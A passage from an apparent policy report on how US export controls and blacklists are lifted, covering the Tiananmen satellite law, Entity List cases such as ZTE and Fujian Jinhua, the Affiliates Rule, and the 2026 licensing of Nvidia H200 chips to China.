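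The satellite controls ended after American manufacturers, who wanted to sell, lobbied for years to change the law. In the case of the financial sanctions on Iran, by contrast, the president changed the law but the banks stayed away. But exporters lobby for the customers they can hope to win back. In the early 1990s Hughes and others had lobbied for sales to China, which a president could approve with a waiver. By 2010 the industry needed votes in Congress, and asking for sales to China would have lost it votes. The relief went mainly to buyers in countries Congress had never meant to punish. Nothing China did affected the outcome, so a target should not assume that American companies losing sales to it will get the controls on it lifted.

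### What remains of the Tiananmen law in 2026

Section 902 has no expiry date. Its seven suspensions have fared very differently.

| What Congress suspended | What happened to it |
| --- | --- |
| Trade and Development Agency funding | Clinton ended the suspension in January 2001 |
| Nuclear cooperation | Clinton made the required certification in January 1998 |
| Easing of export controls | Waived or obsolete by 2016 |
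| Government investment insurance and finance | Still suspended in 2016; a new agency has since replaced the one that provided it |
| Satellites for launch in China | Suspension still in law, alongside the 2013 ban |
| Arms and other Munitions List items | Still suspended, with rare waivers |
| Crime-control equipment | Still suspended |

Later waivers for military goods were narrow. George W. Bush issued one in 2002 so that Japan could destroy chemical weapons its army had left in China. In June 2010 Obama approved exports of a gene-scanning system for cancer treatment, and that October he issued a waiver for C-130 cargo aircraft used to fight oil spills. The Washington Times (2010) reported that Chinese state media hailed the C-130 waiver as a sign that Washington was moving to lift the arms embargo. The White House replied that it was not selling aircraft to anyone.

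The State Department had also listed the crime-control ban as a sanction for China's violations of religious freedom. USCIRF (2026), the US government's advisory commission on religious freedom, says that sanctions based on findings of such violations lapsed at the end of 2025 because the administration had not renewed them in time. The ban should survive, because section 902, a separate law, also imposes it.

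### The case for tying the president's hands

In 1998 Congress justified the satellite law by writing that business interests "must not be placed above" national security. It had good reason to worry, because Clinton had approved a satellite for a company under criminal investigation, and a secret White House memo of March 1998 reportedly proposed a blanket waiver of the Tiananmen satellite sanctions in return for more Chinese cooperation on missiles. A president who can lift a control may do so to increase exports, please campaign donors or secure a successful summit. A statute prevents that, and it shows rivals that pressing the president for concessions will not work.

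A fixed law suits changing technology poorly. The 1998 list covered satellites that were sensitive then, but the Defense and State Departments found in 2012 that many had become less critical as civilian uses grew and other countries caught up. *Decoupling in Strategic Technologies*, a study by Georgetown University's CSET of the satellite controls as a precedent for AI, found that the controls slowed rivals without stopping them and became much less effective as the technology spread. Some members of Congress also want to write controls on AI chips into law, though those chips become outdated faster than satellites.

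Much of the danger that alarmed Congress came from conversations between engineers. The 1998 act addressed this directly by requiring Defense Department monitors at foreign launches and State Department licences for anyone helping to investigate a failed launch. In 2012 the two departments wanted to keep special controls on launch services and failure investigations while removing ordinary communications satellites from the Munitions List. If Congress had passed only the monitoring and licensing rules in 1998, it could have guarded against another Loral case without applying weapons export rules to every satellite sale to an ally.

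## Blacklisted companies: how they get off US trade lists

The Entity List restricts named buyers, unlike the 1998 satellite law, which restricted a product regardless of who was buying it. A supplier needs a licence from the US Commerce Department to send a listed company any goods covered by US export rules, and for many Chinese companies the department's stated policy is to presume that it will refuse. A company can replace its managers or open its warehouses to inspectors within months, so it ought to have a better chance of earning relief than a country does. Some companies have earned relief this way. Others have waited for years without knowing what would be enough, or got relief through a trade deal that had nothing to do with their conduct.

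### One agency can block a removal

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Entity List. Its 2008 rule, *Authorization To Impose License Requirements for Exports or Reexports to Entities*, gave companies a formal right to ask for removal. The End-User Review Committee, with members from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and from the Treasury when a case calls for it, decides these requests. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the committee can add a company by majority vote, but removal must be unanimous.

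If four agencies vote on a request and each independently has an 80% chance of favouring removal, at least three will favour it 82% of the time, but all four will agree only 41% of the time. An agency that dislikes the result can appeal to two higher committees, which decide by majority, and finally to the president, but the company cannot appeal. One agency's veto therefore stands unless another agency appeals.

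A company petitions for removal by writing to the committee's chair in English and giving its reasons, which BIS estimates takes 15 hours. Knowing what to write is much harder, because the committee's regular reviews consider whether the criteria for listing still apply, and those criteria are very broad. Officials need "specific and articulable facts" that give reasonable cause to believe the company is acting, or might act, against US national security or foreign policy interests. The company need not have broken any law. When exporters asked for clearer limits in 2008, BIS replied that it would be impossible to describe every such act in advance. It also declined to warn companies before listing them or to guarantee existing contracts.

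The committee is supposed to vote within 30 days of receiving a request, though its members can agree unanimously to postpone. But BIS tells companies that it first reviews each request internally, and it sets no time limit for that review. The restrictions stay in force until the government publishes the removal.

Courts offer little help, because Congress exempted these decisions from the usual rules on judicial review. Even finding out the reasons can take a lawsuit. In October 2025 a federal judge ruled that BIS had not justified withholding documents about its listing of the Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC nearly three years earlier, according to WorldECR's *US court rejects BIS bid to withhold Entity List documents* (2025). A company on the separate US list for forced labour can at least go to court to challenge a refusal to remove it. In August, Judge Wang (2026) of the Court of International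 Trade reviewed the refusal to remove the Chinese battery maker Camel Group.

### Many additions, few removals

BIS added 258 entities to the Entity List through four rules in ten months: 140 in December 2024 (*Additions and Modifications to the Entity List*, 2024), 16 in January 2025, 70 in March (a 2025 rule of the same name) and 32 in September (*Additions and Revisions to the Entity List*, 2025). The best-known removals of 2025 were three Indian nuclear bodies and one Chinese company. Both counts are incomplete, and neither includes the number of companies that asked to leave, so the success rate of petitions is unknown. Still, the imbalance is large enough to suggest that companies get onto the list much more easily than they get off it.

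The Chinese company was a unit of Arrow Electronics, an American distributor of electronic parts. BIS listed it in October 2025 and took it off on 10 November. According to BIS's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), the committee had reviewed how several related companies were connected and had received promises of stronger export compliance. The Chinese business outlet Caixin (2025) reported that BIS cleared the company to resume normal business ten days after Arrow took action. A separate entry for Arrow Electronics (Hong Kong) stayed on the list, but BIS removed six of its aliases.

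The procedure can work within weeks, but Arrow had an American parent, a specific fault to correct and a compliance department that could make promises. Most blacklisted Chinese companies have none of these advantages.

### ZTE pleaded guilty and got relief

ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, came under US trade restrictions twice and got them lifted both times. BIS listed it in March 2016 for shipping American goods to Iran. A year later ZTE pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $892 million, and BIS took it off the list that month. The settlement also suspended a further $300 million penalty and a seven-year export ban, which could be imposed if ZTE broke its terms.

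In April 2018 BIS imposed a denial order on ZTE because the company had told officials that it had disciplined the employees involved, when in fact it had paid them bonuses. The order was harsher than the Entity List because it forbade supplies outright instead of requiring a licence. ZTE depended on American chips and stopped its main operations within a month.

President Trump then announced that he was working with China's president, Xi Jinping, to get ZTE back into business. In June ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion fine, put $400 million in escrow, replace its board and senior managers, and accept a compliance team chosen by BIS for ten years. BIS lifted the ban on 13 July, about three months after imposing it. If ZTE cheated again, BIS could take the escrow money and restore the ban.

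Both settlements made snapback depend on a violation by the company. The waivers and licences for Iran had no such condition. ZTE knew what it had to do, and suppliers knew the ban would probably not return just because policy had changed.

Congress was less satisfied, and on 18 June the Senate voted 85 to 10 for a defence bill that would have restored the ban. Many senators thought Trump had traded away a law enforcement case to please Beijing. House and Senate negotiators dropped that provision, but the final act barred federal agencies from buying ZTE's equipment or contracting with companies that relied on it. The Federal Communications Commission later stopped approving new ZTE equipment for sale in the United States. ZTE's settlement with BIS gave it back its American suppliers but did not protect it from Congress or the FCC, whose restrictions greatly reduced its hope of winning American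 customers.

### Jinhua won in court and got nothing

In October 2018 BIS listed Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed Chinese company whose $6 billion memory-chip plant was months from full production. Prosecutors charged Jinhua soon afterwards with stealing designs from the American chipmaker Micron. Jinhua's Taiwanese partner, UMC, pleaded guilty in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. Jinhua went to trial, and Judge Maxine Chesney found it not guilty in February 2024 (*Chinese chipmaker cleared in US criminal trade secrets case*, a Bloomberg story in Air Freight News). Micron had settled its own dispute with Jinhua two months earlier.

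Jinhua still appears to be on the list, since BIS would have to publish a removal and does not seem to have done so. The acquittal did not oblige the committee to act, because the committee needs only reasonable cause to believe that a company poses a risk, a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed for a criminal conviction.

The stated reasons for listing Jinhua went beyond theft. According to the Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd (Jinhua)* (2018), the plant's output, in light of the "likely U.S.-origin technology", threatened the long-term viability of American suppliers. Even if Jinhua disproved the theft, it could remove that threat only by not making memory chips, so in practice much of the listing worked as a denial control.

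Officials may also have a newer reason to keep Jinhua on the list. In August 2023, the leading association of global chip companies said Jinhua was part of a network of secret chip plants that the Chinese technology company Huawei was building. Jinhua had complained throughout the case that the listing threatened its existence.

ZTE admitted its offence and was back in business within three months. Jinhua has been waiting more than eight years to get off the list, even though a judge cleared it. ZTE's admission gave BIS a case to settle. ZTE was also a large customer of American chipmakers, while Jinhua was about to compete with one.

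### Inspections clear some companies

BIS also keeps an Unverified List of companies whose business it has been unable to check. Its restrictions are milder than those of the Entity List. Exporters to these companies can't use licence exceptions, which let them ship some controlled goods without applying for a licence, and they must get a signed statement from the buyer about what it will do with the goods. BIS removes a company once it can confirm, usually by visiting, that the company is genuine and uses the goods as it said.

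In February 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put 33 Chinese entities on its Unverified List, including two sites of WuXi Biologics, which makes drugs for foreign pharmaceutical companies. American officials had been unable to inspect them, partly because of China's pandemic restrictions. WuXi's shares fell by more than a fifth that day, although the company could still buy American equipment. After inspections, BIS removed one site in October and the other in December. In August 2023 it removed 27 more Chinese entities shortly before Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo visited Beijing.

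The condition is clear, but the company cannot meet it alone, because US officials need the Chinese government's permission to visit. Since October 2022, BIS's policy has been to put a company on the Unverified List after 60 days if its government prevents a check, and to start moving it to the Entity List after another 60. This put pressure on Beijing, and the two governments soon arranged many more visits. But it also meant a company could be listed because of a delay it had not caused.

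Leaving the Unverified List isn't always good news. In December 2022, BIS moved YMTC from the Unverified List to the Entity List. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained that BIS avoids naming a company on both lists. An inspection can show where a machine is and who is using it, but BIS's objections to YMTC had more to do with the company's role in China's chip industry.

### India got off by becoming a partner

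After India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, the Commerce Department put scores of Indian nuclear, space and defence organisations on its trade blacklist. No inspection or fine could have undone the tests, and India never gave up its weapons or joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The United States removed Indian organisations from its trade blacklist in stages as relations improved. President George W. Bush lifted most of the sanctions imposed over India's 1998 nuclear tests soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when Washington wanted help in South Asia, and the Commerce Department shortened the Indian part of the list. It removed the headquarters of India's space agency in 2004, several space and nuclear power facilities in 2005, and nine more space and defence bodies in 2011. In January 2025, in President Biden's last week in office, the department removed Indian Rare Earths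 and two nuclear research centres, including Bhabha, which is central to India's nuclear weapons programme.

In return, India passed a tougher export control law in 2005 and, as part of a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, opened its civilian reactors to international inspectors. But these steps did not reverse the conduct behind the listings. A better explanation for the removals is that successive US presidents came to see India as a partner against China. The last of the listed bodies to be removed had waited 26 years, 16 of them after the nuclear agreement took effect.

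Economic relief also lagged, because the Entity List was only one of the barriers. American reactor makers largely stayed out of India after 2008, mainly because a 2010 Indian law exposed suppliers to claims after an accident.

### The Affiliates Rule: relief for two months at a time

For most of the Entity List's history, a parent company's listing did not cover subsidiaries that BIS had not named. BIS changed this on 29 September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, which automatically extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies (Federal Register, 2025). The law firm Fenwick noted that OFAC has long applied a similar test to its own blocking list.

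The test adds together the stakes of listed companies and applies at each level of ownership. If two listed companies own 30% and 20% of a third, the rule covers the third. If a listed company owns 60% of company B, and B owns 50% of company C, the rule also covers C because B is itself restricted, even though the listed company's share of C is only 30%. C might have done nothing wrong and might not know who owns its parent.

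The Affiliates Rule lasted six weeks. China had announced sweeping controls on rare-earth exports on 9 October, and Trump and Xi agreed a truce in South Korea at the end of the month. Under the truce, the United States would suspend the rule for a year and China would suspend the global reach of its new controls, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2025). The Treasury Secretary announced the suspension in a television interview before BIS had published anything, according to another law firm, ArentFox Schiff (2025).

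When BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule, it also scheduled the restrictions to return on 10 November 2026 unless it acted again, even if neither China nor any affiliate had done anything wrong. *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) advised companies to use the time to find out who owned their customers.

Shortly before the deadline, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed it by two months, to 10 January 2027. China also extended its suspension of measures against 11 American companies by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). These companies are on its "unreliable entity list", which bars them from trade with China and new investment there. China did the same for export controls on 16 American entities,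 according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Under both suspensions, Chinese companies apparently still have to apply for permission to deal with the listed American entities, so the relief is closer to a licensing system than to free trade.

*China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who urged Washington to stop using new restrictions as leverage. Beijing had blacklisted American companies during the tariff fight of April 2025 and was now using those listings as similar leverage.

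Two months, about the length of the oil licence that Iran received in June 2026, is long enough for a distributor selling parts from stock. A Chinese affiliate that orders a machine in December for delivery six months later cannot know whether its supplier will be allowed to ship it. BIS estimated that suspending the rule for a year would avoid 245 licence applications, but that figure excludes customers whom suppliers would have dropped without applying.

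The truce has also kept companies off the list. According to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, citing Reuters, the review committee had approved listing the AI company DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 others by June 2026, but the administration was holding back to avoid friction with Beijing. Under the committee's rules, a final decision to add a company counts as clearance from every agency to publish the listing. If the truce ends, the administration could probably list those companies quickly, and it would not have to change the decision because of anything they did in the meantime.

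### Suppliers who stay away anyway

Businesses often cut more ties with a listed company than the law requires. After BIS listed Jinhua, European as well as American suppliers and engineers left Jinjiang, where it was building its plant. American rules cover some European goods, but they do not generally forbid Europeans to work in a Chinese factory. The European departures suggest overcompliance, though some of the suppliers may have been selling controlled equipment.

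The Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies" gives a cleaner test, because for years it had few direct legal effects. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wrote that being on it creates, at a minimum, a "stigma". The list also shuts companies out of some grants and contracts, and from 2026 out of contracts with the Pentagon. Global Times' *AMEC removed from Pentagon blacklist through legal approach*, citing Bloomberg, reported that being listed can discourage other companies from working with those named. The Pentagon removed AMEC, a Chinese maker of chip equipment, in June 2021, later listed it again, and removed it a second time after AMEC took legal action. A supplier that saw AMEC relisted would have reason to be slow to resume business with a company taken off the list.

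On 13 February 2026 the Pentagon posted a new version of its list of Chinese firms linked to the military, adding Alibaba and Baidu and dropping the chipmakers CXMT and YMTC. It withdrew that version about an hour later, according to Reuters' *US Withdraws List of Chinese Firms Linked to Military* (2026). Caixin's *Pentagon Retracts Chinese Military Companies List Twice in Two Days* (2026) described the confusion that followed. TechInsights' *Compliance Monitor Commentary* (2026) reported that the June version included both chipmakers among its 188 entities. Anyone who treated the February version as relief for them would have had to reverse course within four months.

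In July 2026 a Shenzhen government trade bulletin reported that Apple was seeking Washington's approval to buy chips from a Chinese company on a US sanctions list. If the company was on the Pentagon's list or the Entity List, Apple probably did not need approval for an ordinary purchase, since the Entity List restricts sales to a company, not purchases from it. Apple may have wanted political cover.

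Share prices provide similar but less clear evidence. When BIS took Sanan, China's biggest maker of LED chips, and seven other Chinese companies off the Unverified List, Sanan's shares rose by the daily limit of 10%, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's biggest maker of LED chips removed from US 'Unverified List'*. Investors evidently thought the list had been hurting Sanan's business, even though it bans nothing. But Chinese technology shares were rallying generally that day, so the delisting explains only part of the gain.

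Some of this caution is reasonable. In June 2026 BIS announced that the German company Bosch would pay $36 million for shipping about $72 million of sensors and car software to Huawei without a licence. Bosch had exported the products from outside the United States, but they fell under a rule that extends US controls to some foreign-made goods.

The fine was about half the value of the sales. A supplier with a 10% profit margin (an invented figure) would break even at a 20% chance of such a fine, or at a 5% chance of the legal maximum, which is twice the value of the sales. A large bank could tolerate only a fraction of a 1% chance of being fined for business in Iran, because bank fines could be far larger than the business that caused them, while export fines usually grow with the size of the sale. Fines alone therefore explain less of the suppliers' caution than of the banks'. Suppliers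 may be more afraid of a denial order like ZTE's, which would cut them off from American goods.

There is much less evidence about what happens after a company leaves a list. Exporters warned BIS in 2008 that foreign customers would "design out" American parts, and BIS acknowledged some risk of this. A customer that has spent years finding other suppliers may have no reason to switch back, and American companies would bear that loss rather than the company that was listed.

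### Which route out was clearest?

| Route | Case | What earned relief | Time under restriction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspection | WuXi Biologics | US officials checked its sites | 8 to 10 months |
| Settlement | ZTE's 2018 ban | A fine, escrow, new leaders and monitors | 3 months |
| Compliance promises | Arrow's Chinese unit | An explanation of its structure and stronger controls | 1 month |
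| Diplomatic bargain | Indian nuclear and space bodies | Closer relations between the two governments | Up to 26 years |
| Diplomatic bargain | Companies under the Affiliates Rule | China's suspension of its rare-earth controls | 6 weeks, then suspended until January 2027 |
| None so far | Fujian Jinhua | No stated condition | More than 8 years |

Inspection gave companies the clearest condition for removal, because a visit could establish what BIS wanted to know. Settlement was faster and gave companies written terms and protection against a change of policy at BIS, but it requires an offence that the company will admit and for which BIS will set a penalty. A diplomatic bargain can free many companies at once, including some with no case for removal of their own, but a company can only hope that its government has something the United States wants.

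The comparison makes inspection and settlement look somewhat better than they are, because BIS used them for easier cases. BIS put WuXi on the milder list because BIS lacked information, and it could settle with ZTE because ZTE's offence was in the past. If BIS had offered Jinhua inspections, they might have confirmed that its machines were making memory chips, which was what the Commerce Department objected to.

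## AI chips for China: sales approved, few delivered

In 2026 the United States licensed the sale of almost 880,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but the Chinese government kept most of them out of the mainland. Congress held up relief for Russia and banks held it up for Iran, but the main obstacle to the chip sales was China's own government.

AI chips are processors that do huge numbers of calculations at once. Companies use them to train AI models and later to run the finished models for users, which engineers call inference. The American company Nvidia is the leading designer, and TSMC manufactures its chips in Taiwan.

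### From a ban to a licence

The Biden administration began restricting these chips in October 2022 with a denial control that required licences to send the most advanced ones to China. BIS later tightened the limits, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within them.

According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025, then reversed itself about three months later as part of the rare-earths deal. Neither the chip nor China's possible uses for it had changed in the meantime.

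The next chip considered for sale was the H200, which is much more powerful. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) traces the policy change to Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in South Korea in October 2025. Trump said they had discussed China's purchases of American chips, but not Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced generation. In December he announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200 if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing licence applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case, subject to security and supply conditions. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for the change for months.

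Trump called the 25% payment a tariff, and it is formally one. TSMC's finished chips go from Taiwan to the United States, where the importer pays the tariff, and are then exported to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the chips pass through the United States first. Governments rarely earn money directly by lifting sanctions, but if the tariff applied to the full sale price, the $2.4 billion of licensed chips that Nvidia sold to China in the quarter to 25 October would have brought in about $600 million.

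BIS changed its licensing policy by rule, without Congress, and can change it back the same way. No president could adjust the 1998 satellite law. Some members of Congress now want to write the chip limits into law too.

### Licensed, shipped and let in

The United States licensed sales well before chips arrived. In May 2026 Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy Nvidia's H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, but that Nvidia had delivered none. By mid-July a unit of ZTE, the company BIS had cut off from American suppliers in 2018, had also won approval to buy advanced chips.

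On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that H200 shipments had begun but were "very few" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). His figure included Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). In August ByteDance and Tencent took the first notable deliveries (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*). These required Chinese import licences as well as US approval, and Beijing was now issuing those licences case by case.

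The numbers shrink at each stage.

| Stage | Chips | Date of figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies asked BIS to license | 3.4 million | November 2026 |
| BIS approved | 879,868 | November 2026 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong | about 600,000 | Early November 2026 |
| Beijing's reported limit on imports | possibly under 200,000 | July 2026 |
| Arrived on the mainland | about 10,000 for each of several internet companies | Early November 2026 |

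The first two rows cover both Nvidia and AMD chips and come from licence records that the House committee published on 19 November (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026)). Tencent and its subsidiaries had approval for 150,000 chips and Alibaba for 75,000, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The other rows cover only the H200 and come from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. The two Hong Kong and mainland figures are from a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), which attributes the import limit to the technology publication The Information.

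If "several" companies means five, about 50,000 chips had openly reached the mainland, or 6% of the number BIS approved and 1.5% of the number companies requested. Small quantities also arrived through intermediaries. Even if Beijing let in the full 200,000, less than a quarter of the approved chips would arrive. BIS had approved only about 26% of the chips requested, though some of the other applications may still be pending.

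US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so for BIS a chip in a Hong Kong warehouse has already been exported to China, but for the Chinese authorities it has not yet entered the mainland. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, and Tom's Hardware noted that Hong Kong does not have the electricity to run the chips. Buyers therefore get almost no use from the legal relief.

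The stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Kessler's testimony implies that nearly all of the 600,000 chips arrived after mid-July, yet Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter to 25 October. That works out to $4,000 a chip, which cannot be right, because ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that meets the export limits, at a list price of roughly $11,700 each. At that price or more, $2.4 billion pays for about 200,000 H200s at most. Either the stockpile is smaller than Reuters' two sources believed, or Nvidia had not yet counted most of it as sold. Some of it may also have arrived after the quarter ended, in the days before the story appeared on 6 November.

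Prices on the unofficial market are another sign that little relief got through. By the end of October sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, one person told Reuters. Growing demand for AI computing pushed prices up, but a large legal supply should have pulled them down by giving buyers less reason to pay smugglers.

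### Why Beijing held the chips back

China's industry ministry and planning agency did not answer Reuters' questions, so their reasons have to be inferred from what they allowed and blocked. Reuters attributes the limits to concern about depending on American technology. This includes two worries, building a Chinese chip industry and being cut off from American supplies.

The evidence is strongest for the first explanation, that Beijing is protecting its own chipmakers. According to The Information, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission for limited numbers of H200s to train models, but should prefer Chinese processors for inference, which means running finished models. Chinese chips cannot yet match the H200 in training, but they can compete in inference, which is easier, so a Chinese chipmaker loses an order whenever a company buys an H200 for inference.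 A government protecting a young industry would choose roughly this policy. James thought the strategy had already worked, with Chinese chips taking over the market before Nvidia's arrived.

This also explains why Chinese internet companies applied for millions of American chips while their government rationed them. A company that waits for permission goes without computing power it needs now, and it gains nothing when a Chinese chipmaker wins an order.

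Beijing also had good reason to distrust the supply, which is probably why it wants its own chip industry in the first place. Washington had stopped H20 sales and restored them within three months, and it could reverse the January policy just as easily. But chips keep working after exports stop, so if Beijing had mainly feared a cut-off, it would have had every reason to stock up while sales were legal and let in the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. A data centre built on Nvidia chips also depends on Nvidia for software updates and the next generation of chips, which a stockpile can't provide.

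Security worries are the least supported explanation for 2026. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged back doors in the H20, which Nvidia denied. But the use that officials permitted for the H200 was training leading models, one of the most sensitive jobs a chip can do. If they had feared that the chips could spy on users or be disabled from abroad, they would probably have banned that use first.

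The orders for 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards don't fit neatly with any of these reasons. They are worth over $35 billion, more than 14 times Nvidia's licensed H200-type sales in the autumn quarter. If Beijing lets the cards in, it will have accepted considerable dependence on American hardware. So far Reuters has reported the orders but no deliveries.

### Nvidia stops shipping

On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping China its licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. Nvidia's sales forecast contained none. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)).

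The simplest explanation is that hundreds of thousands of chips were already stockpiled in Hong Kong, so Nvidia had little reason to send more, whatever the policy in Washington.

Politics could also explain why the shipments stopped. Huang had resigned the week before Kress's announcement, after reports of a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company whose purchases of Nvidia chips senators are now investigating. On the day of the announcement, Nvidia set up a board committee to oversee national security policy and export controls, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The new chairman, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics" were changing the company's market (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026)). But Kress did not say when the shipments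 had stopped, and if they stopped in October, Huang's departure was not the reason.

The United States also issued new rules that week, though they probably did not force the halt. On 16 November BIS filed an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it, and it came into force on the 19th. The rule targets Chinese companies that use American chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres abroad. None of the main changes listed in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) withdraws the case-by-case policy for the H200.

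Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences for advanced chips, because officials fear that chips sent there end up serving China.

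The same rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme, but it left the text in the regulations for another 18 months, and companies were unsure which parts still applied.

Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal, which saw the rule as a sign that the Huang affair was influencing policy. The affair may have affected the timing, but Kessler had already told Congress in July that more regulation of chips was coming. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A Chinese buyer with a BIS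 licence might reasonably wonder how far it could rely on BIS's assurances if other agencies were writing its rules.

That week, Nvidia stopped the licensed sales to Chinese companies, and BIS made it harder for them to rent the same chips abroad. Officials in Beijing who had argued against relying on American supply could now cite both.

Nvidia reinstated Huang later in November, but it does not appear to have resumed H200 sales to China, and his return did little to make those sales easier. On 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had complied with export controls. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Even if Nvidia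 resumes shipping, its customers will need Beijing's permission to bring the chips to the mainland.

### Relief that nobody had to earn

Iran had to ship out its enriched uranium before the United States waived sanctions in 2016, and ZTE had to pay a fine and replace its managers. China did not have to change anything about its military, its AI industry or its treatment of American technology before Trump offered it the H200. The offer followed a summit and months of lobbying by Nvidia, and came during a trade truce in which each side suspended measures against the other. The security conditions in the January rule apply to exporters and buyers, and the Chinese state promised nothing under them.

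This made the relief easy to grant and easy to drop, since Washington didn't have to verify compliance or prove a violation. When shipments stopped, nobody could say that either Washington or China had broken an arms agreement. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July that Trump had turned export controls into "a bargaining chip" in broader talks with China.

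China had made no concession for the H200 comparable to Iran's surrender of its uranium, so it could take as many chips as suited its industrial policy and leave the rest in Hong Kong. If Iran had turned away its oil customers in 2016, it would have given up the uranium for nothing. China's refusal is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat relief it had won with a real concession.

The refusal suggests that lifting a denial control does less for the target after several years. Such a control gives the target a reason to build its own version of whatever it cannot buy. As that version improves, the target's government values the original less, and the new domestic industry lobbies against letting it back in. After the 1999 change in the satellite rules, Chinese operators went to European manufacturers. For AI chips the replacement is Chinese, so the state has more to protect. India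 is a partial precedent, since its own liability law did more than American export rules to keep US reactor makers out after 2008.

The "share of firms that return" in the formula for what a promise is worth assumes that firms decide for themselves. Here, Nvidia was willing to sell, and Chinese companies asked for more than three times as many chips as BIS approved. But the target's government also has to be willing to allow the trade, and the sender's lawyers and diplomats can do little about that.

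### Should the chips be for sale?

Huang, who has made the best-known case for selling, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". One argument is that engineers who train models on Nvidia chips write their programs for Nvidia's software, which makes it harder to switch to Chinese chips later. Sales also bring in money for American research and, under Trump's arrangement, for the Treasury.

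Beijing's conduct gives this argument some support. Chinese officials evidently think unlimited Nvidia sales would hold back their own chipmakers, since otherwise they would have had no reason to ration a product their companies badly want. But the rationing also weakens the conclusion, because if Beijing decides how much of the market American companies may have, lifting the controls cannot by itself win the market back.

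Opponents of the sales focus on what the chips can do in the next few years. Technopolis News describes them as wanting to starve Chinese AI laboratories of computing power to preserve the American lead. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said at the December hearing that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit and said that Trump's officials had let him (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Warren also said she had never met an American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI technology. Probably neither side wants that, but they disagree about how many of the chips would end up helping the military, and whether China would get similar computing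 power anyway.

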